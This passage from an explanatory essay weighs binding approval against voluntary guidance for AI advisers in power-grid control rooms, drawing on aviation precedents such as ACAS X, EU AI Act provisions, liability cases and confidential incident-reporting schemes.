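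Under the US regulator's review guidance, plants should test major control-room changes with crews, which the AI Act doesn't require. Operators work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, and the plant compares the results with criteria it chose beforehand. If some scenarios included wrong advice, the trial would measure how often crews accept it. A better-known but much more modest use of AI at an American plant is the generative AI tool that Diablo Canyon in California introduced in 2024 to help staff search documents.

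The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them and can take some actions under their oversight, and Level 3 acts with much more independence. A system that helps someone choose an action falls in Level 1B, the upper part of Level 1. EASA's guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, show that the training data cover them, and test the model on data it has not seen. It also asks them to show that users can understand the system's output.

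In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this guidance. The first version focuses on Levels 1 and 2 and on models that learn from fixed datasets. It defers reinforcement learning and generative AI, the methods behind many of the grid advisers described earlier. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Commission must also take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts the relevant aviation rules.

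No regulator in either sector is publicly known to have approved a learned adviser for decisions in an emergency. The closest precedent is ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Engineers specified how aircraft might move and how bad each outcome would be. Instead of engineers writing the rules by hand, a computer calculated the best instruction for each situation and stored the results in tables. The developers then tested the system in millions of simulated encounters, and standards bodies published its specification in 2018. It isn't a learned system in the usual sense, because the engineers supplied the model of the problem and the tables don't change in use.

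Pilots normally have to follow an instruction from a collision warning system at once, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Aviation authorities made this rule clearer after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, killing 71 people. An older system had told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend.

There is a strong argument for approving AI advice systems before use. In the last seconds before a blackout, an operator can't check the advice and can only trust it or ignore it. Thorough approval could justify trusting it. But evidence good enough for an aircraft collision warning would be much harder to collect for a grid, because two aircraft on a collision course have only a few possible manoeuvres, while a large grid has a huge number of possible switching actions.

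### Binding approval or voluntary guidance

Supporters of binding approval can point out that the utility chooses the tool and saves money if it works, but customers bear much of the losses if bad advice contributes to a blackout. The best evidence also has to come from many control rooms, and a company has little reason to publish its failures unless its competitors do too. A regulator could require every company to use the same test incidents and report the results.

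The opposing argument is that companies already face fines and lawsuits if they run their systems badly, so they have good reason to test an adviser even if the law doesn't require it. Regulators may also be slower than the technology. If approval took a year, operators might be left with a model several versions old, and a supplier might delay fixing a known fault to avoid another review. The AI Act's history supports this argument, since lawmakers set a deadline before the standards were ready and then had to postpone it by 16 months. Slow approval would also keep useful advice from operators who are already overwhelmed by alarms.

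The claim about lawsuits is weaker than it looks, because legal limits on liability mean that a utility won't pay for all the harm it causes. After the New York blackout of 1977, courts found that the utility, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent. Yet in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, the state's highest court ruled in 1985 that a tenant who fell on a dark staircase couldn't sue the company, because his landlord held the contract for electricity in that part of the building. The court wanted to keep the company's liability manageable, which may be sensible.

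From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software, including AI, that injures people or damages their private property. They do not cover a factory's lost production in a blackout. An injured person may also struggle to show that the AI's advice contributed to the harm, particularly if the company kept no record of it.

The case for mandatory approval is strongest for emergency advice that operators have no time to check, because neither their judgement nor a later lawsuit can prevent the harm. It is weaker for day-ahead planning, when operators have time to check the advice. A regulator could therefore require approval for emergency uses but only logging and incident reports for planning. It would also need to approve routine updates quickly, for example by having an independent laboratory test them on a fixed set of incidents.

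### What incident reports would reveal

Nobody outside the companies knows how often control-room AI gives wrong advice, how often operators follow that advice or how often the AI prevents an accident. The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities within two days of learning that the system has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty won't apply to an advisory system that doesn't count as a safety component. American grid companies already report major disturbances, but the reporting system wasn't designed to record whether an operator was following an AI's advice.

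Accident reports alone would also be hard to interpret. Suppose advisers across an industry give wrong advice in 100 emergencies a year, operators follow it in 60%, and a tenth of those cases end in a reportable disruption. The regulator would receive six reports, the same number as if the advice were wrong in 600 emergencies and operators followed it in only 10%. In the first case operators need help to recognise bad advice, while in the second the software is the bigger problem.

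To tell these cases apart, regulators need reports of wrong advice that operators caught, and the total number of emergencies in which operators used the tool. Each report should include the tool's log of the incident and its software version. With these, investigators could see whether errors cluster after updates or when sensors fail, and whether a fault in a shared model affects several companies.

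Companies and operators may hide near misses if they expect punishment. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for control rooms would still miss errors that nobody noticed, so companies would also have to review a random sample of the AI's ordinary recommendations. New York's regulators could ask for records of both the reports and the reviews in their audit.
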